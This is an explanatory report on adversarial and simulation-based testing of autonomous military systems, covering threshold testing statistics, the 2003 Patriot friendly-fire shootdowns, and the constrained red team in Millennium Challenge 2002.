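# Adversarial testing of autonomous military systems in simulated environments

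## How weapons are normally tested, and what an adversary in simulation would change

In adversarial testing, an opponent tries to make a machine fail. The opponent can be a search program, an artificial intelligence (AI) trained for the purpose, or a red team of people who play the enemy. Military researchers use this method on autonomous systems, which sense, decide and act without continuous human control. An uncrewed submarine that plans its own route is autonomous, unlike a drone that a pilot steers by radio. Most of this testing takes place in simulation, where a computer can run thousands of encounters in the time it takes to prepare one on a test range.

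When armed forces buy a weapon, they normally specify what it must do, set a minimum for each important measure, and run a modest number of planned trials to see whether it meets those minimums. These trials measure how well the weapon performs across a chosen set of conditions, but a weapon can score well on average and still fail almost every time in a particular situation. An adversarial test looks for the conditions in which the weapon performs worst.

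### From requirement to threshold

In the United States, the process starts years before any flight test. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, describes it in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). Engineers begin with a concept of operations, an account of how the armed forces mean to use the new system. From it they derive requirements for the whole system, then for its subsystems, then for single components, until they have a detailed design. The most important requirements become key performance parameters, and the next most important become key system attributes. Each has a threshold, the minimum acceptable value, such as a range in kilometres or a share of targets hit.

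Testing then moves back from the components to the whole system. Developmental testing compares parts, and later the complete system, with their specifications, while engineers can still correct the design. In operational testing, the weapon's users operate it. Federal law defines this as a field test under realistic conditions to determine whether the weapon is effective and suitable in combat for "typical military users". Each armed service has an independent organisation for these tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sits above these organisations and heads an office, DOT&E, that dates from 1983 and reports to the Secretary of Defense. In 2023 the Pentagon listed about 270 programmes under test oversight.

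Suppose an interceptor must hit at least 80% of incoming drones to pass a threshold test. Testers fix the conditions (target speeds, altitudes, day or night), fire 30 interceptors and count 24 hits. The interceptor passes because its raw score is exactly 80%. But 24 hits in 30 shots are consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 61% to 92%, so the true rate could still be below the requirement.

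Planners set a weapon's requirements at the outset, based on what they know and expect of the enemy, but the last operational tests may come years later. The Defense Science Board found that the outside world often changes in between, so a weapon can meet its specification and still fall short in operational testing.

### Why live trials are few

Hypersonic weapons, which fly faster than five times the speed of sound, are an extreme example of how expensive weapons testing can be. Their flight tests need large stretches of instrumented range for safety and data collection. Ground facilities cannot fully replace flight tests. To reproduce flight at fifteen times the speed of sound and 150,000 feet, a wind tunnel would need air at roughly 13,600 °C, which only facilities with extremely short pulses can supply. Developers therefore rely on partial tests and numerical models. The Defense Science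 Board adds that physical testing may not be possible for some new technologies.

Exercises that join several services are logistically hard, expensive and often disrupted by schedules and budgets, according to *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026), a paper by two former heads of DOT&E with the software engineer John Robert. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) points out that most AI needs many test points, but human participants can get through only a small number of cases.

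Testers can run only a few trials, so they use a statistical technique called design of experiments to learn more from each one. They vary several factors at once, instead of one at a time, according to a plan that makes every trial yield information about each factor. Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory regard this as routine for a mature platform with a new engine or sensor, because the method reduces a large set of variables to an efficient test plan. It works best where performance changes smoothly. If a radar detects a target at 40 kilometres in light rain and 30 in heavy rain, an engineer can reasonably estimate the range in moderate rain.

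### Putting the opponent into the simulation

Military simulation comes in three kinds, which testers often combine. Live simulation uses real people with real equipment, as in a field exercise. Virtual simulation puts real people in simulators, and constructive simulation has simulated people operating simulated equipment. In a combined test, a real drone might fly over empty desert while its computer receives data about simulated enemy aircraft, one of them flown by a pilot in a simulator on the ground.

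For an autonomous system, the most useful property of such a range is that it can run the same decision-making software that would be used in war. The simulator sends the software artificial sensor readings, the software returns commands, the simulator moves a model of the vehicle accordingly, and the cycle repeats. The sensors, airframe, weather and enemy are still approximations.

Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) describe how an opponent could operate in this loop in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that works for the Pentagon. An algorithm picks the conditions of a test case, and the simulator runs the case with the real software. The algorithm then receives a score for how badly the system did and uses it to pick harder conditions. This is reinforcement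 learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, and here the reward is the system's failure. They call the environment in this arrangement a "thinking adversary". The autonomous system can learn as well, so that each side improves against the other.

Haugh and colleagues want this because many military uses require very harmful events to be very rare, and designed experiments cannot give that assurance for software with an enormous number of possible states and abrupt changes of behaviour between them. A search concentrates the tests where unacceptable behaviour is most likely. For this search, they want a simulator that explores decisions rapidly rather than one that models physics in high resolution. A faster, cruder model leaves more room for a sim-to-real gap, a difference between behaviour in the simulator and in the world. Engineers therefore need to validate the simulation,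 or check that it is close enough to reality for its purpose, before they act on a failure it produces.

### Average case and worst case

A little notation makes the contrast exact. Let *s* stand for one scenario, a full description of a situation: positions, weather, enemy actions. All the scenarios that a test could set up form the scenario space. Let *f(s)* be the probability that the system fails in scenario *s*, and let *w(s)* be the weight of that scenario in the test mix, with all the weights adding up to 1. A threshold test estimates the average failure rate:

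*p* = Σ *w(s)* · *f(s)*

and passes the system if *p* appears to lie below an agreed limit. An adversarial test looks for the worst case:

*f*\* = max *f(s)*, over all *s* in Ω

where Ω is the set of feasible scenarios. The average depends on *w*, which somebody has to choose. Two careful test teams, one with more night trials than the other, can report different failure rates for the same weapon. The worst case does not depend on *w* at all, but everything hangs on what the testers admit into Ω.

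Suppose a system always fails in certain scenarios, which make up 0.1% of the mix, and never fails in the others. Its average failure rate is 0.001, which would satisfy most thresholds, and the chance that 30 random trials include at least one failure is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. Yet its worst-case failure rate is *f*\* = 1, and an enemy who knows the weakness can choose those scenarios every time. Even an enemy who can bring them about in only half of all encounters raises the failure rate from 0.001 to about 0.5.

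More random trials help, but slowly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need to bring that probability down to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* runs without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free random runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
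| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Thirty clean trials thus rule out only failure rates above about one in ten. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs, and a single failure among them would push the total to about 47,000. At two live trials a day, 30,000 runs would take 41 years, while a simulator that needs a minute per run would finish them on one machine in three weeks. Even 30,000 runs are too few for some hazards. Armed forces accept munitions only after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) observe in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that nobody can establish such figures by trials alone. The safety case rests on an argument that combines many sorts of evidence.

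Simulation lets testers run many trials, but it doesn't make those trials representative. Random runs support a claim about the mix of scenarios *w* from which testers drew them, and Sparrow and colleagues think the right mix for an autonomous system is probably unknown even when there is no enemy. An adversarial search doesn't require testers to know the mix, but it can't give them a failure rate. The worst scenario it finds is a lower bound on the worst that exists, and a search that finds nothing may only have been weak or short. Its efficiency also depends on how failures are distributed. An algorithm can follow near-misses to a failure if they get closer as conditions approach it, but if failures are isolated points with no warning around them, even a clever search does little better than chance.

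Setting the boundary of Ω requires human judgement because a search program can return impossible situations. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below −40 °C. They also want experts to estimate how likely the damaging conditions are. This makes more sense for weather than for anything an enemy controls, because a condition that almost never occurs by accident becomes common once an enemy benefits from it.

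### How fair is "minimal-threshold"?

Critics can describe traditional testing as testing to a minimum, and the P-8A Poseidon, a US Navy submarine hunter based on the Boeing 737, is a strong example. DOT&E (2015) warned that the aircraft could meet every threshold for its key parameters and attributes and still have serious shortfalls in its mission. The requirements covered matters such as reliability, self-protection, radios, and the carriage of weapons and sonobuoys (floating listening devices) over set distances, but none required the aircraft to find and sink a submarine. The director wrote that, in the extreme, a contractor could meet them all with an aircraft that had "no mission capability whatsoever".

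The P-8A also provides a defence of established testing, which showed without any search algorithm that an aircraft can exceed its requirements and still fall short in a mission. Admiral Harry Harris, then commander of the Pacific Fleet, said after a flight that the P-8A was beating its key performance parameters "by a wide margin", according to *Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes* (2014). Operational testers had flown it under realistic conditions between September 2012 and March 2013, and their director, Michael Gilmore, concluded from those flights that it was not effective for searching wide areas for submarines, as Australian Aviation reported. Both could be right, since Harris was comparing the aircraft with its specified parameters and Gilmore was judging how well it performed a mission.

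"Minimal-threshold" therefore describes the requirements, and developmental tests that check only those requirements, much better than it describes good operational testing. DOT&E describes operational tests that use designed experiments and statistical analysis, and that cover the intended missions, the system's whole operating envelope, and realistic physical and cyber threats. It has also defended the expense of these tests, arguing that many problems show up only in realistic conditions and that finding them before mass production avoids costly refits.

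Testing against a threshold has practical advantages over a worst-case search. A programme manager can budget for 30 trials, and a buyer can compare two rival interceptors by putting both through the same 30. The government and the contractor agree on the threshold beforehand, and auditors or legislators can later check whether the weapon reached it. The failures an adversarial search finds depend on the searcher's skill and computing time. A sufficiently strong opponent defeats any weapon, so finding a failure seldom settles whether to buy it.

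Operational tests usually lack an opponent who studies the specific system being tested and adapts to it over many attempts. Cyber testing is a partial exception, since its red teams attack the actual networks and software. In most other trials, the testers decide on the threat in advance and run it a few times.

### Where autonomy strains the practice

The basic steps of a test are the same for autonomous systems as for other systems. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) list them as identifying the system's tasks, the measurable outcomes, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and test points that allow conclusions about performance across the conditions. They argue that autonomy changes how well the standard techniques work at each step. The problem is greatest at the last step, where testers use the performance they observed to infer how the system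 would perform in situations they did not observe.

Testers of conventional weapons have long relied on operators' training and common sense to prevent accidents that no specification mentions. In an autonomous system, software takes over those decisions, so testers have to check explicitly for actions that a sensible person would not have taken. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the absence of an operator in continuous control as a key challenge.

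Ordinary tests work well for an automatic function like an anti-lock brake, which reacts to a simple sensor reading. Testing becomes difficult when software fuses many inputs, keeps a running model of the world and composes its own courses of action. There are then too many combinations of inputs, memory and mission to test even a representative sample, a problem engineers call state-space explosion. Interpolating between tested cases does not work either, because, as Porter and colleagues note, testers cannot infer what a black-box system, one whose reasoning they cannot inspect, will do in scenarios they have not tried. The engineer's guess about moderate rain would be unreliable here, since a small change in the scene may tip the software into a different decision.

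Software also changes faster than test campaigns can follow. The Defense Science Board examined Kessel Run, a US Air Force programme that writes software for air operations centres. The programme delivered new software once a week on average, or once every 3.3 hours when all its applications were counted together. Its staff complained that operational testers often judged the software against old requirements that no longer matched what users wanted. Kessel Run's code was not safety-critical, so its managers could release it first and repair it later. A weapon's managers have less freedom to do this, and every update weakens the evidence from earlier trials. Systems that keep learning in service are even harder to test. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) cites an earlier study of autonomy that called conventional test capabilities "inadequate for testing software that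 learns and adapts".

A single weakness is more valuable to an enemy when many machines share the same design and training. Pilots differ, so a trick that fools one may not fool another. Sparrow and colleagues warn that identical machines are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment across a whole force. In the notation above, a scenario with *f(s)* = 1 is then a weakness of the entire fleet.

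Systems that don't fire weapons now strain testing methods too. In June 2026 the US Department of War, the new name of the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing in its announcement. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) examines how much confidence current methods can justify in such systems. It notes that their output passes through human operators, so how much those operators rely on it is part of the systems' performance.

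### The enemy who is missing from the test

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, raised a more basic objection in 2018. In *Technology Roulette*, his report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he argued that complex and opaque military technologies will produce accidents and that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* reports his point that peacetime military tests cannot really replicate what an enemy will do, because the enemy will try to surprise, so the AI will face some tactics and technologies for the first time in battle. Developers of civilian AI, by contrast, can test it where it will be used, as the makers of self-driving cars did on public roads.

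The argument applies most strongly to average-case testing. A car maker can estimate *w* by driving, because future traffic will mostly resemble current traffic. In war, the enemy sets much of *w* and has a strong incentive to put the weight on scenarios where *f(s)* is high. Adversarial testing addresses this part of the objection by discarding *w* and searching directly for the bad scenarios.

A simulated opponent can use only the moves its programmers have given it, so even a long search of Ω will not find a jammer that nobody has imagined. But Danzig claims that some enemy behaviour will be new, not all of it. Intelligence services know many existing weapons and tactics, and if a system loses to those in simulation, its makers have a weakness to repair before an enemy does something new. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give its testers and contractors common,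 validated simulation tools, possibly including shared models of adversary threats. That would reduce duplicated work and make results easier to compare, but every programme could end up with the same blind spots.

Danzig's remedy included extensive use of red teams, to provide an outside view and guard against groupthink. A human team can at least invent a move that isn't on the software's list, if the rules of the exercise allow it. Schmidt and Guertin, who concede that "No test fully anticipates a wily opponent", want systems that their makers can change quickly when an enemy does something new. Porter and colleagues propose that testers estimate how fast an adversary can find a new way to exploit a system and how fast its owners can counter it. They expect that fielding such systems will make sense only if the owners are faster.

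## The Patriot missile's friendly-fire errors in 2003

In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. No Iraqi aircraft took off during the war, and the errors happened without the new enemy behaviour that Danzig worried about. Similar errors had been occurring in exercises since 1988.

### How Patriot decides to fire

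A typical battery has a radar, an engagement control station and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, an overview by the Washington think tank CSIS. The radar tracks an object, and a computer classifies it by its flight profile and other characteristics. One of these is whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. IFF modes include the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and the encrypted Mode 4.

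Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, thought Safeguard's logic unsuitable for Patriot, which works at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for manual engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode, which gave them few points at which they could influence an engagement.

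In 2003 Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. Ground crew checked the Tornado's IFF before the engines started and found it working. The aircraft flew its mission over Iraq and returned to Kuwait as the second of a pair, following the published speeds and heights. Shortly before 02:48 local time on 23 March, it began to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base.

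A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply, so the crew fired. The target was actually a Tornado jet, and the Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, killing both crew members instantly. According to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a human had approved the shot.

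The board traced the misclassification to the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A working IFF system would have prevented the shot. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had responded to any IFF query during its mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded.

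The battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States, and the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board believed this might help explain the missing codes. It also thought that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

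The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) quotes a Patriot platoon leader who complained that, with so much going on at once, "all it trains you to do is just react". The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, and thought that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds.

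According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes because they were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. It also blamed return routes that didn't account for the locations of the Patriot batteries.

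### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. This precaution failed near Karbala on 2 April, and the official summary and Hawley give different accounts of how.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of the incident. One battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how operators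 had confused a jet with a much faster missile.

In Hawley's version, the missile track was a false one created by electromagnetic interference between radars, not a real one confused with the jet. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The newer type of Patriot missile switches to its own seeker near its target. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker locked onto the F/A-18.

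The accounts may be compatible. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when two Patriot radars close together track the same aircraft, their pulses can produce a false ballistic missile track. The F/A-18 could therefore have caused the false track that the operators took for a missile. That would not establish whether the command centre meant to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), in its report on Patriot's performance in the war, warned that investigators often lacked the data to determine exact causes.

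According to Central Command, nobody was disciplined, although an Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Rare errors in a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage or casualties. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries deployed, Patriots could potentially have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

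If the software had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, then over 41,000 sorties it would have reported about four false missiles alongside nine real ones, and almost a third of its missile alarms would have been wrong. The same error rate would hardly matter in a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft. The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited such an attack but was a poor fit for the war in Iraq.

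### What the Army already knew

The news agency UPI (2003) reported on exercises and simulations that had exposed the danger years earlier. In the 1988 exercise Green Flag, organisers jammed radio and identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. When friendly jets strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired on" them 50% of the time. With IFF restored, the figure fell to 6%. A 1993 test put aircraft and air defences in the same airspace, and the National Research Council later described the level of simulated friendly fire as unacceptably high.

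A simulation study presented in 1995 found that crews could cut friendly-fire losses by 86%, without letting any more hostile aircraft through, if they waited 60 seconds before firing. Friendly aircraft strayed off their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile ones stayed off them for at least 90. The delay would have been hard to apply to the Tornado, since a crew that expects a missile to hit its own radar cannot safely wait a minute.

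Operational tests had also found that Patriot misclassified tracks. Hawley writes that developers did not fully correct the problem in later software and that operator training did not cover it. The Army assumed that crews would compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode. After the war, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

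IFF was another known weakness. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The Army acknowledged in its own lessons-learned briefing that electronic identification had shown "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

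Sources disagree about how far the losses were avoidable. Scharre classes both as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex, fast-reacting systems. *Machine Failing* accepts this mainly for the F/A-18, whose false track would have been hard to foresee. It blames the Tornado loss on a development process that sought operators' views only when the design was almost finished. The evidence favours this distinction, because the Army had seen both the misclassification and the poor IFF before the war. The Tornado's hidden power fault was new, but the Patriot crew needed to know only that an aircraft giving no IFF response might be friendly.

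Hawley's review of two decades of Patriot assessments helps to explain the inaction. Evaluators tended to dismiss human errors as isolated training issues that could be fixed later, but most were never fixed. He saw the same pattern in 2006, when the Army tested software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent", and planners rewrote test events to work around poorly prepared crews. Programme managers had to produce a repair plan for a hardware fault, but the evaluators had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. In 2017 Hawley wrote that friendly-fire incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

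### What a search could have found

No investigator ran an adversarial search over simulated air traffic, so what it would have found can only be inferred from the recorded causes. Such a search would test Patriot's classification software by varying each aircraft's speed, height, rate of descent and heading relative to the battery, and whether its IFF replied. It would score each flight by how closely it met the criteria for a missile. The search would not need to model a cunning enemy, since ordinary landings and broken transponders would be enough to cause misclassifications.

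The Tornado's misclassification is the best candidate for discovery by adversarial search, because there are few variables and the search can adjust a flight that meets most of the criteria until it meets them all. It would probably have returned an aircraft descending towards the radar with its IFF silent. If planners had compared this result with the return routes to Ali Al Salem, they could have seen that a routine landing might look like an attack. Testing random flights would have been far less efficient. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, and ruling out a rate that low with 95% confidence takes some 60,000 sorties without a shootdown, more than the coalition flew in the war.

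Although a search can switch off a simulated transponder, it cannot discover that a real one has a power fault the cockpit does not display. Engineers would have had to test the Tornado's equipment to find that fault. Similarly, a simulator can cut a battery's data link and withhold its Mode 1 codes, but only if testers think to include a battery that goes to war before its communications equipment arrives. A deployment exercise with a real network would have been more likely to reveal that problem.

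A search would probably have missed the false track near Karbala, because a fast, simple simulator of the kind Haugh and colleagues want would feed the software ready-made tracks and would not model interference between radars. To find the fault, testers needed real radars operating side by side, or a signal model detailed enough to reproduce the interference.

A search over switch settings would quickly have shown that a battery in automatic mode fires when a launcher becomes ready and a missile track is active, which is how the system was supposed to work. An exercise with real people would have been needed to test whether a tactical director would remember this under pressure, when the standby procedure was only days old.

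Testing crew trust also required real crews, although simulation could have measured how much depended on them. Testers could have programmed a simulated operator to approve every recommendation. That is a reasonable worst case if, as Hawley argues, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Any mistaken shootdowns in the simulation would be errors that a real crew had to catch. To learn how many a real crew would catch, testers would have to surprise soldiers with confusing situations, as the Defense Science Board later recommended for training.

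For weaknesses the Army already knew about, an adversarial search could only have made the warnings more precise. A map of the flight paths that Patriot mistook for missiles would have been harder to dismiss as an isolated training issue. But Green Flag had already put the danger to friendly jets without IFF at 50%, and fifteen years later the Army still sent Patriot to war with an IFF system it knew was unreliable.

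## Millennium Challenge 2002 and the limits placed on a human adversary

A human opponent can invent attacks that no programmer anticipated, but an exercise's sponsor decides which attacks to allow and which results to accept. In the summer of 2002, the US armed forces held an exercise called Millennium Challenge 2002. A retired general playing the enemy sank much of a simulated American fleet in minutes. The organisers restored most of the ships and then took control of his forces.

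The exercise tested concepts and commanders, not autonomous machines. It is relevant to this report because both sides left detailed accounts of how an institution treated a free-thinking opponent.

### A test of new ways to command

Congress ordered the exercise, and U.S. Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed ways for the services to fight together, ran it from 24 July to 15 August. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the aim was to assess whether a joint task force could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade. The command wanted to shorten campaigns from months to weeks. Two of its ideas for doing so became important in the dispute. Effects-based operations combine military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure. Operational net assessment pools intelligence from many agencies to predict how an enemy will react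 to each move.

*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which is based on interviews with most of the senior officials, puts the cost of the exercise at $250 million. Some 13,500 service members took part at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites, and engineers linked 42 simulation programs into one network. The journalist Nate Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that about 20% of the forces were live and the rest were simulated.

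The scenario was set in 2007, in a Gulf state resembling Iran or Iraq. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the American side, Blue, with 350 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the enemy, Red, with 90. A control group supervised both sides and ruled on the outcomes of their battles.

Van Riper had reason to distrust the arrangement. In an exercise the year before, controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. This time General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, promised "free play" and said the opposing force could win.

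### Ten minutes in the Gulf

Van Riper described his preparations in a report to the command, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He expected Blue to intercept electronic messages, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal aircraft with lights. According to an account published in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Red's ships and aircraft repeated harmless-looking manoeuvres for several days, and the attack began with code words in the morning call to prayer. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft rehearsed the strike over land, but Blue did not react.

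Blue had sent Red an eight-point ultimatum that expired the next day. Van Riper knew Red's political leaders could not accept the last point, surrender, and the US government had recently announced a doctrine of pre-emption, so he decided to strike first. Red fired missiles from shore launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats loaded with explosives rushed the fleet. The missiles overwhelmed the fleet's Aegis defence system. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk within about ten minutes, including the aircraft carrier. Other accounts put the number at 16.

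These totals depended partly on human judgement. A retired Navy officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare estimated the losses from the hits the simulation recorded. Van Riper wrote that Red's small boats had "minimal effects" in the exercise, although the speedboats feature in many retellings.

The defeat put the live part of the exercise at risk. Real troops were waiting at Fort Bragg, off San Diego and at Fort Irwin to practise landing by force, which the simulated fleet had to support. Kernan told the control group to refloat the ships, and later recalled that he "didn't have a lot of choice". The group counted only four ships as lost, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Jones, one adjudicator argued that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. Van Riper believed that the controllers had set the losses by working backwards from the smallest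 fleet Blue needed to continue.

### The limits on Red

Some of the limits were in place before the attack, and others were added afterward. Van Riper's report lists them with the reasons the controllers gave him, and he rated how much each would affect the assessment of the concepts.

| Limit on Red | Controllers' reason | Van Riper's rating of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on Blue forces deploying before the start | Blue could not revise its orders in that period | Moderate |
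| No significant attacks on its own initiative from 21:00 to 09:00 | Too few staff to run the exercise around the clock | Significant |
| No shooting down of a civilian aircraft carrying Blue's forces | The deployment software could not stop or change its run | Moderate to significant |
| Exercise director gives orders to Red's chief of staff, from 29 July | Simulated forces had to match the live landing | Very significant |
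| No chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander | Significant |
| Surrender on two of four disputed islands, 5 August | Blue lacked the forces to take all four | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting |

The fourth limit effectively ended Van Riper's command. On 29 July the controllers told Red's units to switch on their air defence radars and absorb Blue's strikes. If the strikes failed to clear a path for the landing, staff would turn off the surviving defences in the simulation. According to Zenko, the controllers also forbade Red to fire on Blue's V-22 and C-130 transport aircraft. Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders, and six days into the exercise he stepped down to become an adviser.

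The scripting continued without him. From 1 August, Blue's sensors failed to find the simulated Red commander, so controllers scripted his location each day from 5 August until 9 August, when Blue's special forces killed him as planned.

Officials gave several reasons for the ban on chemical weapons. Van Riper's superiors first told him that using them did not fit the character he was playing. He replied in his report that the designers had expressly made the character willing to use them if Blue invaded. When Red asked again on 1 August, the controllers answered that Blue's response would require a higher level of secrecy than the exercise allowed. In a press briefing that September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan gave the more practical reason that the C-17 transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In war, he said,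 he would have waited for the chemicals to disperse or landed elsewhere, but the exercise had no time or training area to spare.

### Rigged, or short of time?

Van Riper concluded that the result was "preordained from at least 31 July" and that Millennium Challenge could count only as training. Kernan disagreed, arguing that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. An exercise measures how well forces carry out known doctrine, while this experiment needed certain events to happen so that staff could study how commanders planned for them. Kernan explained that in one forced raid, whether Blue's commander won mattered less than whether he could gather intelligence and plan quickly.

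Joint Forces Command settled the factual part of the dispute in its final report, which Zenko quotes. It wrote that the controllers constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", and that this "ensured a blue team operational victory". The 752-page report took about ten years to reach the public. The Pentagon released part of Van Riper's own report in 2024, after a review by five agencies and eleven years after it was requested, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024).

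Zenko accepts that the organisers scripted the ending but thinks the familiar story relies too heavily on Van Riper. Congress had demanded live forces as well as simulation. Van Riper, a prominent sceptic of the concepts being tested, set out to expose their weaknesses, while his sponsors were determined to validate them. Zenko also defends the refloating as necessary to complete the rest of the programme.

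There is a good case for refloating Blue's ships. Restarting after a loss is one of the main advantages of simulation, and stopping on the fourth day would have wasted most of the exercise. The later limits on Red did more damage. Zenko reports that Blue applied the lessons of its defeat and fended off Red's subsequent attacks. But the controllers restricted Red at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from Blue's learning and how much from a weaker enemy.

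After the scripted victory, officials told the press that the exercise had validated every major concept, but in September Kernan put forward only two of the four main ones. He thought that effects-based operations and operational net assessment needed more work. Gary Anderson, a member of the red team, and Dave Dilegge later wrote in Small Wars Journal (2015) that the command's credibility "never recovered".

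### Did flaws in the simulation sink the fleet?

Kernan blamed part of the defeat on where the simulation had placed the ships. The live ships had to stay in peacetime training lanes close to the coast. When the simulation matched its fleet to their positions, ships that would normally fight from beyond the horizon appeared within sight of Red's shore. Kernan described their appearance to reporters as "Whoops, there they are", and Van Riper attacked at about that time. The error must have helped Red by shortening the distance its missiles had to fly, but it only partly explains Blue's exposure, because the organisers had already chosen to start play with a carrier group and an amphibious group inside the Gulf.

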